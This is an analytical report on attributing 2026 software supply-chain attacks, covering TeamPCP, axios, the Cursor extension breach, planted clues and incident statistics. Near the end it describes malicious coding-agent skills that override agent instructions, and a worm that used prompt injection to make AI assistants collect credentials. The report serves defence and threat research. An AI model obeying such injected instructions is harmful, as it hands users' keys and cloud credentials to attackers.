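Police had been investigating for months before Flare published its findings. According to the press conference transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the Australian Federal Police and the FBI began parallel investigations in April 2026, after several security companies sent them information. SafeBreach's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI then issued an alert on 2 July describing TeamPCP's methods and technical traces.

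On 26 August, police searched properties in and around Perth and arrested two men. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that one man faces eight charges, including unauthorised modification of data, possessing and supplying data to commit a computer offence, and refusing to hand over device passwords. The other faces six related charges. Police allege that both were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their roles.

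The maximum sentences add up to 82 years, 56 for one man and 26 for the other. Martin notes that courts often let sentences for several offences run at the same time, so the total is a poor guide to the likely punishment.

Both men appeared in Perth Magistrates Court on 27 August. 91.7 The Wave's *Mandurah man charged over role in alleged sophisticated cybercrime syndicate* reports that the court remanded them in custody, and Shepparton News reports that the court adjourned their cases to 18 September for a mention, a short procedural hearing. No court had tested the evidence at that point, so the charges were still allegations.

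Flare says it confirmed its findings with law enforcement, which is some support for them. However, the arrests are not fully independent confirmation of what security companies had concluded, because those companies helped start the investigation and provided information that police called "crucial".

The seized devices could provide much better evidence. Police took 100 terabytes of data from one address alone and were still examining it the next day. Private messages, wallet keys or unpublished malware on a suspect's computer would be much harder to explain away than a matching profile picture, though a court would still have to consider who else had used the computer.

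### One leader or a loose community

The FBI and the Australian police described the suspects differently at the same press conference. The FBI's representative called one of them the alleged leader of TeamPCP, and SecurityWeek's *Australia Arrests 2 Alleged TeamPCP Hackers* also attributes that description to the FBI. When a journalist asked the Australian commander to confirm it, he said only that police would allege that the two men were members.

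The Australian police also called TeamPCP a highly organised syndicate. But Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors", with one person at its centre and no single operator in charge. KrebsOnSecurity identifies that central person as someone other than the two men arrested. According to Flare, TeamPCP told Forbes that it was a loose group of teenagers and young adults who could not find paid work.

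The alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity in a July interview that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March 2026, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that at least one other person had taken over. If that is true, he was not in charge during the worm attacks and the GitHub breach in May. But he had an obvious reason to play down his role.

The domain evidence does not show whether the person who registered masscan.cloud stayed involved or handed the domain to somebody else. Flare found that the May worm used it as a command server, which might suggest that whoever controlled the domain was still involved. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that its main address had stopped pointing to the old command server by April, while other parts of the domain kept working.

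Part of the disagreement may be about what "leader" means. One member could own the servers while another writes the malware and a third does most of the talking. The spokesperson would be the easiest to find, because they leave the most public traces, and investigators could mistake them for the leader. Larsen's description probably fits the public evidence best, since TeamPCP shared a chat server with several other criminal groups. It also allows for some members having far more influence than others.

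If one man ran TeamPCP, arresting him could cripple it, but if it is a community, other members can continue with the same tools and contacts. The FBI said it was investigating other people in several countries, and Eriksen told Otto that "there will be another TeamPCP" because the conditions that produced it remain. A company should not cut its estimate of attempted thefts because of these arrests until it has seen several quieter months.

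Identifying a suspect has not settled the group's motive either. The alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that he had made about $20,000 in total from TeamPCP and had never done it for money or fame. But he also said he got involved because he needed help making money from stolen GitHub credentials, and one of his charges concerns criminal proceeds of at least $100,000. Eriksen thinks the group's motives are a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideology. Payment records might show how much each member earned, though a member who earned little may still have hoped for more.

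### The axios compromise

In the March 2026 attack on axios, investigators named a state but did not publicly identify the individuals who carried it out. Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests, and a huge number of other packages depend on it. On 31 March, an attacker used a maintainer's hijacked account to publish two malicious versions on npm. These versions pulled in an extra package that installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. They were available for about three hours.

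The timing of the axios attack made TeamPCP an obvious suspect, as it came a week after the LiteLLM compromise and four days after the Telnyx one. Ransom-ISAC's *Supply Chain Confidence* (2026), an advisory published on 3 April, includes axios in its summary of TeamPCP's campaign. Like the two earlier attacks, the axios attack used a popular package to reach developers, but many attackers do this, so the similarity is poor evidence that the same group was responsible.

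Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the attack to a group it calls UNC1069, which it links to North Korea and considers financially motivated. Its main evidence was the backdoor, an updated version of one UNC1069 had used before. It also found overlaps with the group's earlier infrastructure, including a connection to the command server from a VPN address UNC1069 had used before.

Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state actor, and said the malicious versions contacted that actor's infrastructure. Security companies build their clusters from their own data, so Google's UNC1069 and Microsoft's Sapphire Sleet overlap but may not cover exactly the same incidents. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", a label Google also gives TeamPCP.

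The backdoor is stronger evidence than the copied code in TeamPCP's payloads if UNC1069 had kept the backdoor private. An outsider would have needed the older version and the skill to develop it further. The VPN address is weaker evidence because a VPN company's customers share its addresses. However, an unrelated attacker is unlikely to have used both the same backdoor and the same address. Google and Microsoft also named the same country, using data they collect separately. They may have exchanged information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two wholly independent findings would be.

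The attribution to North Korea has two stages. The axios evidence connects the attack to a known group, and much older evidence connects that group to the state. In a hypothetical case where an analyst is 90% sure of each stage and the possible errors are unrelated, the analyst should be only 81% sure that North Korea was responsible. The same caution applies whenever a company names a state after analysing a single piece of malware. Analysts also have to consider a false flag, in which one attacker plants clues to implicate another.

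Attributing an attack to a state does not establish that the motive was espionage. North Korean groups have stolen large amounts of cryptocurrency, and Google's description of UNC1069 as financially motivated fits that record. In a company's threat model, UNC1069 therefore belongs mainly under theft, alongside TeamPCP, though it may be more patient and better resourced.

Courts are also much less likely to test this kind of attribution. At the press conference in Perth, the Australian commander said the attackers his force confronts are typically in countries where it cannot arrest and prosecute them, so it uses measures such as sanctions instead. A government can impose sanctions without proving its case in criminal court. Outsiders therefore have to judge such an attribution largely by the evidence companies and governments choose to publish.

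### Amazon's wider claim about North Korea

*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon blamed the same North Korean actor, also known as BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima, for a surge in attacks on open-source packages. Amazon's claim covers much more than one compromised package, so it needs more evidence. Strong evidence about axios would not show that the actor was also behind a similar-looking package, so each attack in the surge must be linked to the group separately.

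Amazon also warned that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like and helping the attackers disguise malware inside trusted software. This could make both detection and attribution harder. Analysts sometimes recognise programmers by habits such as how they name things or which mistakes they repeat, and a language model can remove traces of those habits from the code or give many attackers' code the same ones.

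An attack's sophistication is also becoming weaker evidence that a state or an experienced gang was behind it. Eriksen told KrebsOnSecurity that language models have greatly reduced the work needed to turn a published technique into a working campaign.

AI does less to weaken the evidence attackers leave when they log in, pay for servers or reuse an old password. Eriksen expects attackers who gain capability this quickly to be careless and "leave evidence everywhere". Code hosts, registries and payment companies hold much of that evidence, so attribution may increasingly depend on how long they keep records and whether they share them with investigators.

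## When attribution is uncertain: unknown actors, imitators and planted clues

On 29 October 2026 an attacker used the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, to distribute altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor worked out the attacker's route within about two weeks. But on 20 November Rojas (2026) still could not name a culprit or motive in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*.

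### How the attacker reached Cursor's marketplace

Cursor had hired Fireworks AI, which trains and runs AI models for other businesses, and given it an access key to a shared storage area. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker obtained it.

The key only allowed its holder to read files, but the files were records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025, and some contained unmasked credentials. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of model training. The attacker used the credentials to enter several online services that Cursor's staff relied on. These held archived source code, emails, customer support data and some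 credentials that customers had sent to the support team.

Another credential in this internal data gave the attacker access to the marketplace's cache, which stores copies of extensions for download. Cursor normally gets these extensions from Open VSX, a public marketplace. By replacing the cached copies, the attacker could use the real name of Anthropic's extension without compromising Anthropic's accounts or build pipeline.

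Like TeamPCP, this attacker used credentials from one victim to reach the next. Unusually, the first useful credentials came from coding agent records that Cursor had shared as training data. Such records can include any key that appears in a file the agent reads or a command it runs, so a threat model should treat them as a store of credentials.

### Eleven hours and at most 5,000 users

The altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The notice at first listed only version 2.1.313, but Cursor later added 2.1.312, so anyone who checked only for 2.1.313 would need to check again.

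Cursor initially wrote that the attack had affected at most 5,000 users. Rojas quotes its later wording, that at most 5,000 users had requested the cached versions and had "potentially received the malicious build". The figure is therefore an upper limit on deliveries, and the number of infected machines could be much lower. Some users' editors may have updated the extension automatically, without the users choosing to install anything that day.

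Once loaded, the extension added the attacker's login key to the user's account, tried to turn on the computer's remote login service, and opened an outgoing connection through which the attacker could get back in. It also installed a program to restore that connection whenever it dropped.

Mistakes in the code prevented much of this from working. Hall (2026) analysed it in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* for Phorion, the security company that detected the attack. On a Mac, the code lacked the administrator rights needed to check whether remote login was off. It misread the resulting error message and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. On Windows, it tried to run the setup command through a program that a standard Windows computer does not have. Cursor adds that turning on remote login requires administrator rights on most machines, so even correct code would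 often have failed.

Macs with remote login already on had no such protection. Developers are probably more likely than most people to use that setting, so more than a few machines may have been exposed. On the other machines, the extension still sent the attacker details about the computer and left the login key behind. Cursor had the attacker's server shut down, which closed the return connection, but uninstalling the extension does not remove the key.

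The attacker remained active after Cursor removed the extension. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that Cursor found and blocked the last known activity three days later, on 1 November.

### A mistaken first report

Early reports placed the compromise elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) said on 30 October that the malicious version was on Open VSX, and suggested that an intruder might have compromised an Anthropic employee or some other part of the publishing process. It acknowledged that it had not established where the copy it analysed came from.

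Cursor later said that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's own extension had been compromised, and Microsoft confirmed that its marketplace had never carried the malicious packages. The early mistake was understandable, since the file carried Anthropic's name and was otherwise identical to the real extension. But an investigator who looked for a culprit on that basis would have examined Anthropic's staff while the attacker was still active at Cursor.

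### Which motives fit the Cursor attack

Hall believes that the attacker wanted long-term interactive access, the ability to log in and work on a victim's computer over time. The data the extension collected fits this aim. It included the computer's name, its internet address, the email address the developer used for code, and the names of up to 40 settings that seemed to hold keys or passwords. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension did not collect the keys themselves, and nobody observed a further payload.

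An attacker in a hurry would have taken the keys at once, as TeamPCP's malware did. Collecting only the keys' names makes more sense for someone who planned to go through the list, identify employers from the email addresses, and choose which machines to enter. Such an attacker could be a criminal selling access, an extortionist looking for rich companies, or a spy.

The attack was conspicuous for an espionage operation, because it sent a backdoor to everyone who requested the extension, and the backdoor sent its reports to the attackers unencrypted. But spies sometimes infect many more targets than they pursue. The SolarWinds attackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, delivered their implant to about 18,000 customers and followed up on only a small fraction of them.

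Embarrassment fits poorly as a motive, because the attacker labelled the login key to look like routine telemetry and made the extension hide its errors. Destruction remains possible, since anyone who can log in can also delete files, but the code contains no sign that destruction was the aim.

Cursor may not have been the original target. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October, and that Uber and Notion have also traced incidents to Fireworks. Uber's intruder read driver's licence data, while Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI. If one actor was behind all three incidents, that actor probably broke into Fireworks first and then looked for ways to use what it found there. The licence data would also make a criminal motive a little more likely, because it is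 useful for fraud.

Nobody has shown that a single actor was responsible, though. On 9 November, Fireworks told customers about its second breach in weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Two or more intruders could have taken different keys.

The motive should therefore stay "unknown" in an incident database. Theft or the sale of access seems somewhat more likely than espionage, mainly because criminals carried out most comparable developer-tool attacks with a known motive. For planning, a team could count the incident partly under each motive, as with Amazon Q.

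The most promising leads are probably records that the attacker could not alter, such as the hosting company's payment and login data for the server. Shutting down the server ended any chance of watching who used it next, but Cursor was right to shut it down because some developers' computers were still connecting to it about once a minute.

### When anyone can copy the evidence

The malicious extension contained two encryption keys that could mislead a future investigator. One was the public half of the attacker's login key. Cursor and OpenSourceMalware published it to help victims search for it, so anyone can now put it in their own malware and implicate the Cursor attacker. Finding this key in another attack would therefore prove little. A successful login with it would be strong evidence that the same attacker was involved, because logging in also requires the private half.

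The other was a private key that the extension used to connect to the attacker's server. Anyone with a copy of the extension also has the key, so even using it successfully would not identify the attacker.

Publication weakened the evidence against TeamPCP more, because anyone could use the third version of its Shai-Hulud worm once the source code appeared online in May 2026. After that, a match with the worm's code was weaker evidence that TeamPCP had carried out an attack.

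Suppose an analyst who has not yet seen a new worm's code thinks there is a 20% chance that TeamPCP launched it. If TeamPCP used the Shai-Hulud code in 90% of its worm attacks and other groups used it in 1% of theirs, finding the code would raise that probability to about 96%. If the code's release led other groups to use it in 30% of their attacks, finding it would raise the probability only to about 43%. The analyst should then say that TeamPCP was probably not responsible, even though the code matches perfectly.

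The release would also have brought in attackers who could not have written a worm themselves. That lowers the 20% starting figure, so the true answer could be below 43%.

TeamPCP's $1,000 contest made attribution harder, even with perfect records. Dataminr, whose analysis Krebs quotes, thought the prize was also a way to find talent. TeamPCP compared the prize to a participation trophy and told entrants, "if you find something good you will be paid way more". The group could therefore be involved in an attack with the worm in several ways.

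| Who launched the attack | TeamPCP's part in it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A member | Carried it out | Login records or private messages linking a member to the attack |
| An entrant who sold the access | Encouraged it and bought the results | A payment, followed by TeamPCP using the stolen credentials |
| An entrant who sold nothing | Encouraged it | A contest entry, with no later dealings |
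| Somebody unconnected | None, beyond any part in releasing the code | Separate servers, and stolen data that TeamPCP cannot read |

A headline blaming TeamPCP would be right for the first row, half right for the second, misleading for the third and wrong for the fourth. Lin's distinction between the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible helps here, but the contest blurs it, because an entrant who chose the target, broke in alone and sold the results afterwards was not really following orders.

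Calling the worm a "third version" also complicates attribution, because the label describes how the code developed and doesn't show that one author wrote every version. The code could have passed from one group to another, and Wiz had already suggested that different people might have been behind the first two waves.

### The Miasma worm

Some reports attribute a worm called Miasma to TeamPCP. If they do so because its code resembles Shai-Hulud's, the argument has the weakness just described.

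Three kinds of evidence would make the attribution more convincing. The first is code that Miasma shares with TeamPCP's private tools but that is missing from the public release. The second is an infection from before the release, when few outsiders could have had the code. The third is stolen data going to a server that the group demonstrably controlled at the time. The third would be the strongest, though an entrant hoping to sell access might also send data straight to the buyer.

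Without such evidence, it is more accurate to describe Miasma as similar to Shai-Hulud and its operator as unknown. Defenders can block the worm whoever operates it, but attributing every worm built from the same code to TeamPCP could badly inflate the count of the group's attacks.

### Planted clues and invented people

Imitators can mislead investigators without meaning to, but the makers of Olympic Destroyer did so deliberately. Their malware disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018. Researchers accused different countries because they found similarities between the malware and tools from North Korea, China and Russia.

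The strongest clue seemed to be a hidden record of the software used to build the program, which exactly matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean group. *The devil's in the Rich header* (Kaspersky, 2018) showed that somebody had forged the record, which described an older compiler than the one that built the program. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one, but no court has tried them.

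Copying the record was easy, but making every other detail consistent with it would have been much harder. Because a copied clue matches the original exactly, an exact match doesn't show that the clue is genuine. Analysts should therefore check whether a striking clue is consistent with evidence that the attacker would have found difficult to change.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, relied on a different kind of deception. The project had one overworked volunteer maintainer. In 2021, an account under the name "Jia Tan" began sending useful contributions. Other accounts with little history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and put the backdoor into two releases in early 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March after noticing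 that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

Over a year later, no government or company had publicly established who Jia Tan was. Flare traced TeamPCP's alias to a person through an old username and reused passwords, but Jia Tan seems to have had no earlier online presence. The account's recorded time zone mostly suggested East Asia, while some entries and the pattern of working hours suggested Eastern Europe. Neither the time zones nor the working hours are strong evidence, because anyone can change a computer's clock.

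The best clue to the motive is the attacker's patience. Doing unpaid work for more than two years to gain access to a huge number of servers looks more like espionage than quick theft, although a well-funded criminal group could have done the same. When the maintainer of a package that AI tools depend on is judging a contributor, a long record of good contributions shows competence but is only weak evidence of honesty.

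### Recognising authors when AI writes the code

Coding style can identify a program's author with high accuracy under test conditions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, trained a classifier on entries to a Google coding competition and then used it to identify who had written other entries. It was correct 94% of the time among 1,600 programmers and 98% among 250.

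Those conditions were much easier than the ones in a real investigation. The program had samples from every candidate, and the author was always one of them. Each entry had a single author. But malware writers copy from one another, and investigators may have no sample of the culprit's earlier work.

Attackers could fake coding style even before they had good language models. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, automatically rewrote programs without changing what they did. The accuracy of the attribution methods they tested fell from over 88% to 1%. Their technique required a lot of expertise, but now anyone can ask a model to rewrite a file in a different style.

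Language models have recognisable coding styles. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a C program, and it was right about 95% of the time. That could help an investigator establish that two pieces of malware came from the same model. But if millions of people use that model, knowing this barely helps identify the person who used it to write the malware.

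None of the three studies used AI-written malware from real attacks. A more direct test would have the same programmers write several tools with and without a model's help, then measure how often a classifier could still identify who wrote each one. The result would probably depend on how much the programmers edited the model's output. Attackers leave little personal style in code they accept unchanged, but may leave plenty if they rewrite half of it.

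The mistakes in the Cursor malware suggest that the attacker was careless at the last step, but they are poor evidence of who the attacker was. A person might have written the code for Linux and never tried it on Windows, or a model might have written it for someone who never tested it at all.

When attackers use a commercial model, the company that runs it may have better evidence of who they are than the code provides. Its records could link a conversation to an account, a payment and an internet address. Attackers can avoid leaving such records by running freely available models on computers they have broken into, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing.

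### Whether defenders need to know who did it

Cursor's response is good evidence that defenders don't need to know who attacked them in order to respond. The company removed the extension, rebuilt its marketplace, replaced exposed credentials and cut off Fireworks' access without publicly naming anyone. It would have needed to take the same steps whether the attacker was a spy or a teenager.

Naming an actor also costs money and can go wrong. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of what one company could gain from it. Suppose the company can't isolate its agents more strictly and can afford only one of the other two measures. Short-lived credentials would save it $24,000 a year. Backups would save $20,000, or $40,000 if destructive attacks are twice as common as it first thought. If it considers both rates equally likely, it should buy backups, for an average saving of $30,000.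 If an investigation could establish the true rate, the company would buy credentials at the lower rate and backups at the higher one, for an average saving of $32,000, which is $2,000 a year more than without the investigation.

So even a perfect answer would be worth only $2,000 a year to that company, far less than a serious investigation would cost, and most software teams have good reason not to try. But the same answer would be worth a total of $2 million a year to 1,000 such companies, so it makes sense for governments and security companies to investigate and share the results.

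Grouping activity into clusters by attacker is more useful to a victim than naming the attacker, because the repair can depend on it. Cursor had to decide that one intruder had copied from the storage area, logged in to its internal services and changed its cache. If there had been two intruders, cutting off Fireworks might have left the second with a way in.

Linking attacks to each other can also help people predict the next target. Once analysts had linked the Trivy and Checkmarx attacks in March, other makers of developer tools had good reason to expect that the same people would use stolen publishing keys against them. They did not need to know that the group called itself TeamPCP or who its members were.

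Police do need to identify attackers to arrest them. Arrests may stop those people from carrying out more attacks, and seized computers can reveal other victims. But the investigation that led to the Perth arrests took about four months, and the May worm and the GitHub breach both happened during that time.

### Deterrence when the evidence is imperfect

The remaining argument for naming attackers is that fear of punishment might stop others. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses this mathematically. Several potential attackers face one defender, who wants to punish only the guilty party but has imperfect evidence of who attacked. Each attacker weighs the gains from attacking against the risk of punishment.

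One result is that an aggressive attacker makes the others bolder. Suppose only groups A and B carry out attacks, they attack equally often, and an attack leaves no useful clues, so the chance that B did it is 50%. If A starts to attack three times as often, that chance falls to 25%. B now has less to fear and attacks more, which makes A look a little less suspicious.

In March 2026, TeamPCP was attacking so many packages that one advisory included the axios compromise in its campaign, though Google and Microsoft attributed that compromise to North Korea. There is no evidence that the North Korean group timed its attack to be mistaken for TeamPCP's, but the timing would have suited that purpose.

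In the model, better forensic evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a certain pattern of clues means A is guilty 70% of the time, and a government imposes sanctions whenever it is at least 60% sure. It will punish A whenever the pattern appears. Then investigators invent a test that proves A's guilt in half of the cases where A is responsible and gives no result in all others. When there is no result, the probability that A did it drops to 54%, so the government does nothing, and A escapes punishment for half of its attacks that fit the pattern.

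That is still an improvement for anyone A might have framed, since the government no longer punishes A for other people's attacks. Whether it is better overall depends on how harmful a wrongful punishment would be. Sanctions against the wrong country could do much more damage than a missed chance to deter a thief.

Some changes always strengthen deterrence in the model, including detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify, raising fewer false alarms, and failing to detect attacks that would otherwise be blamed on the wrong party. Committing to a punishment policy in advance also helps the defender, although the best policy does not always involve punishing more.

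Conclusions about deterrence between states apply less well to many attackers of AI developer tools. A software company cannot lawfully retaliate, and prosecutors cannot reach suspects in some countries. People who attack for notoriety may welcome being identified. Deterrence is therefore a reason for governments to pursue attribution, but a weak reason for a company to pay for it.

A company can still help investigators with little effort by saving its evidence before it repairs the damage. Rebuilding a server removes an intruder's tools, but it can also erase the login records and files that would link the attack to another. Cursor rebuilt its marketplace and redeployed its production systems. Anyone doing the same should copy the affected machines first, and ask suppliers and hosting companies to keep their records before they are routinely deleted.

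## Counts across many incidents: motives, targets and time to detection

In the worked example, the choice between backups and short-lived credentials depended on how often attackers try to destroy data. A company can't estimate that rate from a single case, so it has to look at counts across many incidents.

*Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) analyses 461 supply-chain incidents reported between 1 January and 28 July 2026. Malik's team at the backup company Rubrik labelled each incident by what the attackers did, which software they hit and, where known, who they were. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* covers a longer period but fewer attacks, with 59 campaigns and 657 malicious package versions from June 2024 to early June 2026. Both collections start from attacks that somebody had already identified as malicious.

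*Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), from the security company Intel 471, summarises the company's review of attacks from September 2025 to June 2026. The review covers campaigns including Shai-Hulud, Miasma, TeamPCP's attacks and the axios attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Intel 471 Warns of Expanding Software Supply Chain Attacks*. Intel 471 chose notable attacks, so its review is better evidence of how attackers' methods changed than of how common each motive is.

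### What the attackers wanted

Malik's team could identify the attackers' behaviour in 335 incidents. Of these, 52.5% involved credential theft, 34.6% backdoors, 24.2% worms and 9.9% ransomware. One attack can fall into several categories.

Malik calls credential theft the attackers' "primary objective", but these figures describe behaviour, which doesn't establish motive because spies and criminals both need credentials. Intel 471 more cautiously says that stealing credentials is often the main goal, and that attackers can make money from them directly or use them to get further into the pipeline.

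Malik's descriptions of named groups allow a rough estimate of motive. The team had a named actor for 132 incidents, and about 79 of those involve ten groups for which Malik gives a motive. Financially motivated groups, including TeamPCP and several linked to North Korea, were behind about 70 of the 79 (89%). Two espionage groups were behind six (8%), and Lapsus$, which Malik says seeks money or notoriety, was behind three (4%). Malik doesn't give destruction as the motive for any of the ten groups.

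This estimate leaves out most of the 461 incidents because they have no named actor. It also assigns the same motive to every attack by a group, so TeamPCP's wiper for Iranian machines would count as financially motivated.

The true share of espionage is probably higher than 8%, because spies try harder to stay hidden. Malik describes how the group Lotus Blossom controlled the update system of the text editor Notepad++ for about six months before anyone noticed. If investigators detect spying campaigns only a third as often as other attacks, the true share would be about 20%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but they are unlikely to be equal.

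Destruction is harder to estimate, because Malik has no category for wipers. The closest category is ransomware, with about 33 incidents compared with 176 for credential theft. Ransomware gangs want money, but their victims can still lose data permanently. Malik reports that a fault in the ransomware used by Vect, TeamPCP's partner, destroys larger files even if the victim pays.

The worked example assumed one destructive attack for every 20 thefts. If the company used Malik's ratio instead, backups would save it about $75,000 a year, slightly more than the $67,000 stricter isolation would save. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it covers all kinds of supply-chain attack and some incidents may count as both theft and ransomware. But a company worried about losing data for any reason should probably assume a higher rate than one in 20.

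### Counting packages or campaigns

Registry counts are much larger than Malik's, but they provide less information about motive. Sonatype (2026), a company that monitors open-source software, found 21,764 malicious packages in the first quarter of 2026, bringing its running total to about 1.35 million. Its *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* reports that the total had passed 1.8 million by the end of June. The second quarter therefore added about 20 times as many packages as the first. Sonatype attributes the volume mainly to mass abuse of npm, and warns that package counts are not a good measure of risk.

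Such a flood can distort the apparent mix of motives. Suppose there are ten campaigns in a year, some of them run by thieves, and one of the thieves releases a worm that infects 370 packages.

| Motive | Campaigns | Packages | Share of campaigns | Share of packages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theft | 6 | 390 | 60% | 97.5% |
| Espionage | 2 | 2 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Destruction | 1 | 6 | 10% | 1.5% |
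| Publicity | 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Total | 10 | 400 | 100% | 100% |

Counting by package would make theft look like the motive of almost every attacker. If the worm's author had wanted to destroy data instead, destruction would account for 94% of packages but only 20% of campaigns.

Real data can be just as lopsided. Of the 346 malicious packages Phoenix Security recorded in May 2026, 226 came from a single wave of the mini Shai-Hulud worm, one of 14 campaigns that month.

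The same problem affects the skills that people install in coding agents. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills. The two main types were 110 "data thieves", which fetched and ran outside code, and 16 "agent hijackers", which tried to override the agent's instructions. But one publisher made 85 of the 157 skills, and nearly all of those 85 seem to have been data thieves. Counting that publisher's skills as one campaign leaves roughly 28 data thieves and 16 hijackers, which reduces the ratio from about 7:1 to less than 2:1.

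Campaign counts depend on where analysts decide one campaign ends and the next begins. Phoenix Security attributes 19 of the 59 campaigns it counts to TeamPCP, but another analyst might treat several of those as one long operation.

Download counts are a better guide than package counts to how likely a company is to install malware. Researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*.

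### What counts as malicious

Vendors' totals differ partly because each vendor counts what its own products detect. For 2025, Phoenix Security reports 454,600 new malicious packages, while ReversingLabs found just over 10,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Totals also depend on each vendor's definitions. Sonatype's second-quarter figures for PyPI include 3,286 "potentially unwanted applications", more than the 2,155 packages that stole secrets.

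Researchers also use different labels for the same behaviour. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) lists 4,350 npm packages that sent data to attackers, but only 232 under credential theft. Anyone comparing the second figure with Malik's 52.5% might wrongly conclude that npm attackers have little interest in credentials.

The number of editor extensions counted as malicious can depend on how many antivirus engines must flag them. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) checked Visual Studio Code extensions with a service that runs many engines. It found 835 extensions flagged by at least one engine but only 26 flagged by four or more, and counted only those 26 as malicious. Microsoft's reviewers can examine an extension more closely. In the first half of 2025 they investigated 136 extensions and removed 110, according to Microsoft (2025).

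An extension can also be harmless when it is counted and become malicious later. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 73 Fake VS Code Extensions Delivering GlassWorm v2 Malware* (2026) reports that researchers had confirmed only six of the 73 as malicious. The others seemed to be sleepers, meant to be made malicious by a later update.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used one of the strictest tests for malicious skills. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287. They ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake keys, then manually reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample. This is a minimum, because most of the rejected candidates they rechecked contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test.

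Phoenix Security's scanner rated 15.6% of 42,480 skills and 6.9% of 11,909 extensions as risky. In a closer scan of 3,267 skills, the most frequently triggered rule flagged skills that run commands, which many legitimate skills need to do. The ratings are useful for deciding what to inspect, but the percentages greatly overstate how many authors mean harm.

The two approaches produce very different counts even for a single store. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub, or about 2%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800, about 20% of the store. According to *Technical Report* (2026), Snyk's figure was bound to be low because its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Some of the gap may also reflect different dates, because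 attackers were uploading skills in bulk.

Stores remove malicious items when they find them, so a later scan misses those already removed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) warns of this survivorship bias in its own sample from December 2025. Detectors can also miss new methods. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 malicious PyPI packages over three months, 94.4% of which attacked during installation. But Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) reports that Intel 471 found attackers moving away from installation scripts in 2026. In May, for example, the hijacked npm package node-ipc ran its malicious code only when an application loaded it. A scanner that checks only installation scripts would not count such attacks.

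### How often AI tools were the target

AI featured in 85 of Malik's 461 incidents (18%), with a monthly peak of 28% in February 2026. The 85 include attacks on AI software, theft of keys to AI services and malicious skills, but also attackers' use of AI to automate their own work. The share in which an AI developer tool was the target must therefore be lower.

Phoenix Security found that at least 14 of its 59 campaigns, or 24%, used AI agent tooling to deliver an attack or maintain access. It cautions that it had limited visibility before 2025, so the apparent growth may be exaggerated. Neither source counts attacks on tools, keys and configuration files separately, though both describe examples of each.

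Malik reports that 15 fraudulent extensions for JetBrains code editors, built to steal AI keys, were installed nearly 70,000 times. Intel 471's review describes a worm called SANDWORM_MODE, which in February 2026 added malicious connectors to the configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf. It then used prompt injection to make the assistants collect login keys and cloud credentials. The source code of the Miasma worm, released in June, also contains a module for tampering with AI assistants' configuration files. Intel 471 does not expect large numbers of imitators, because using such malware kits well still takes considerable skill.

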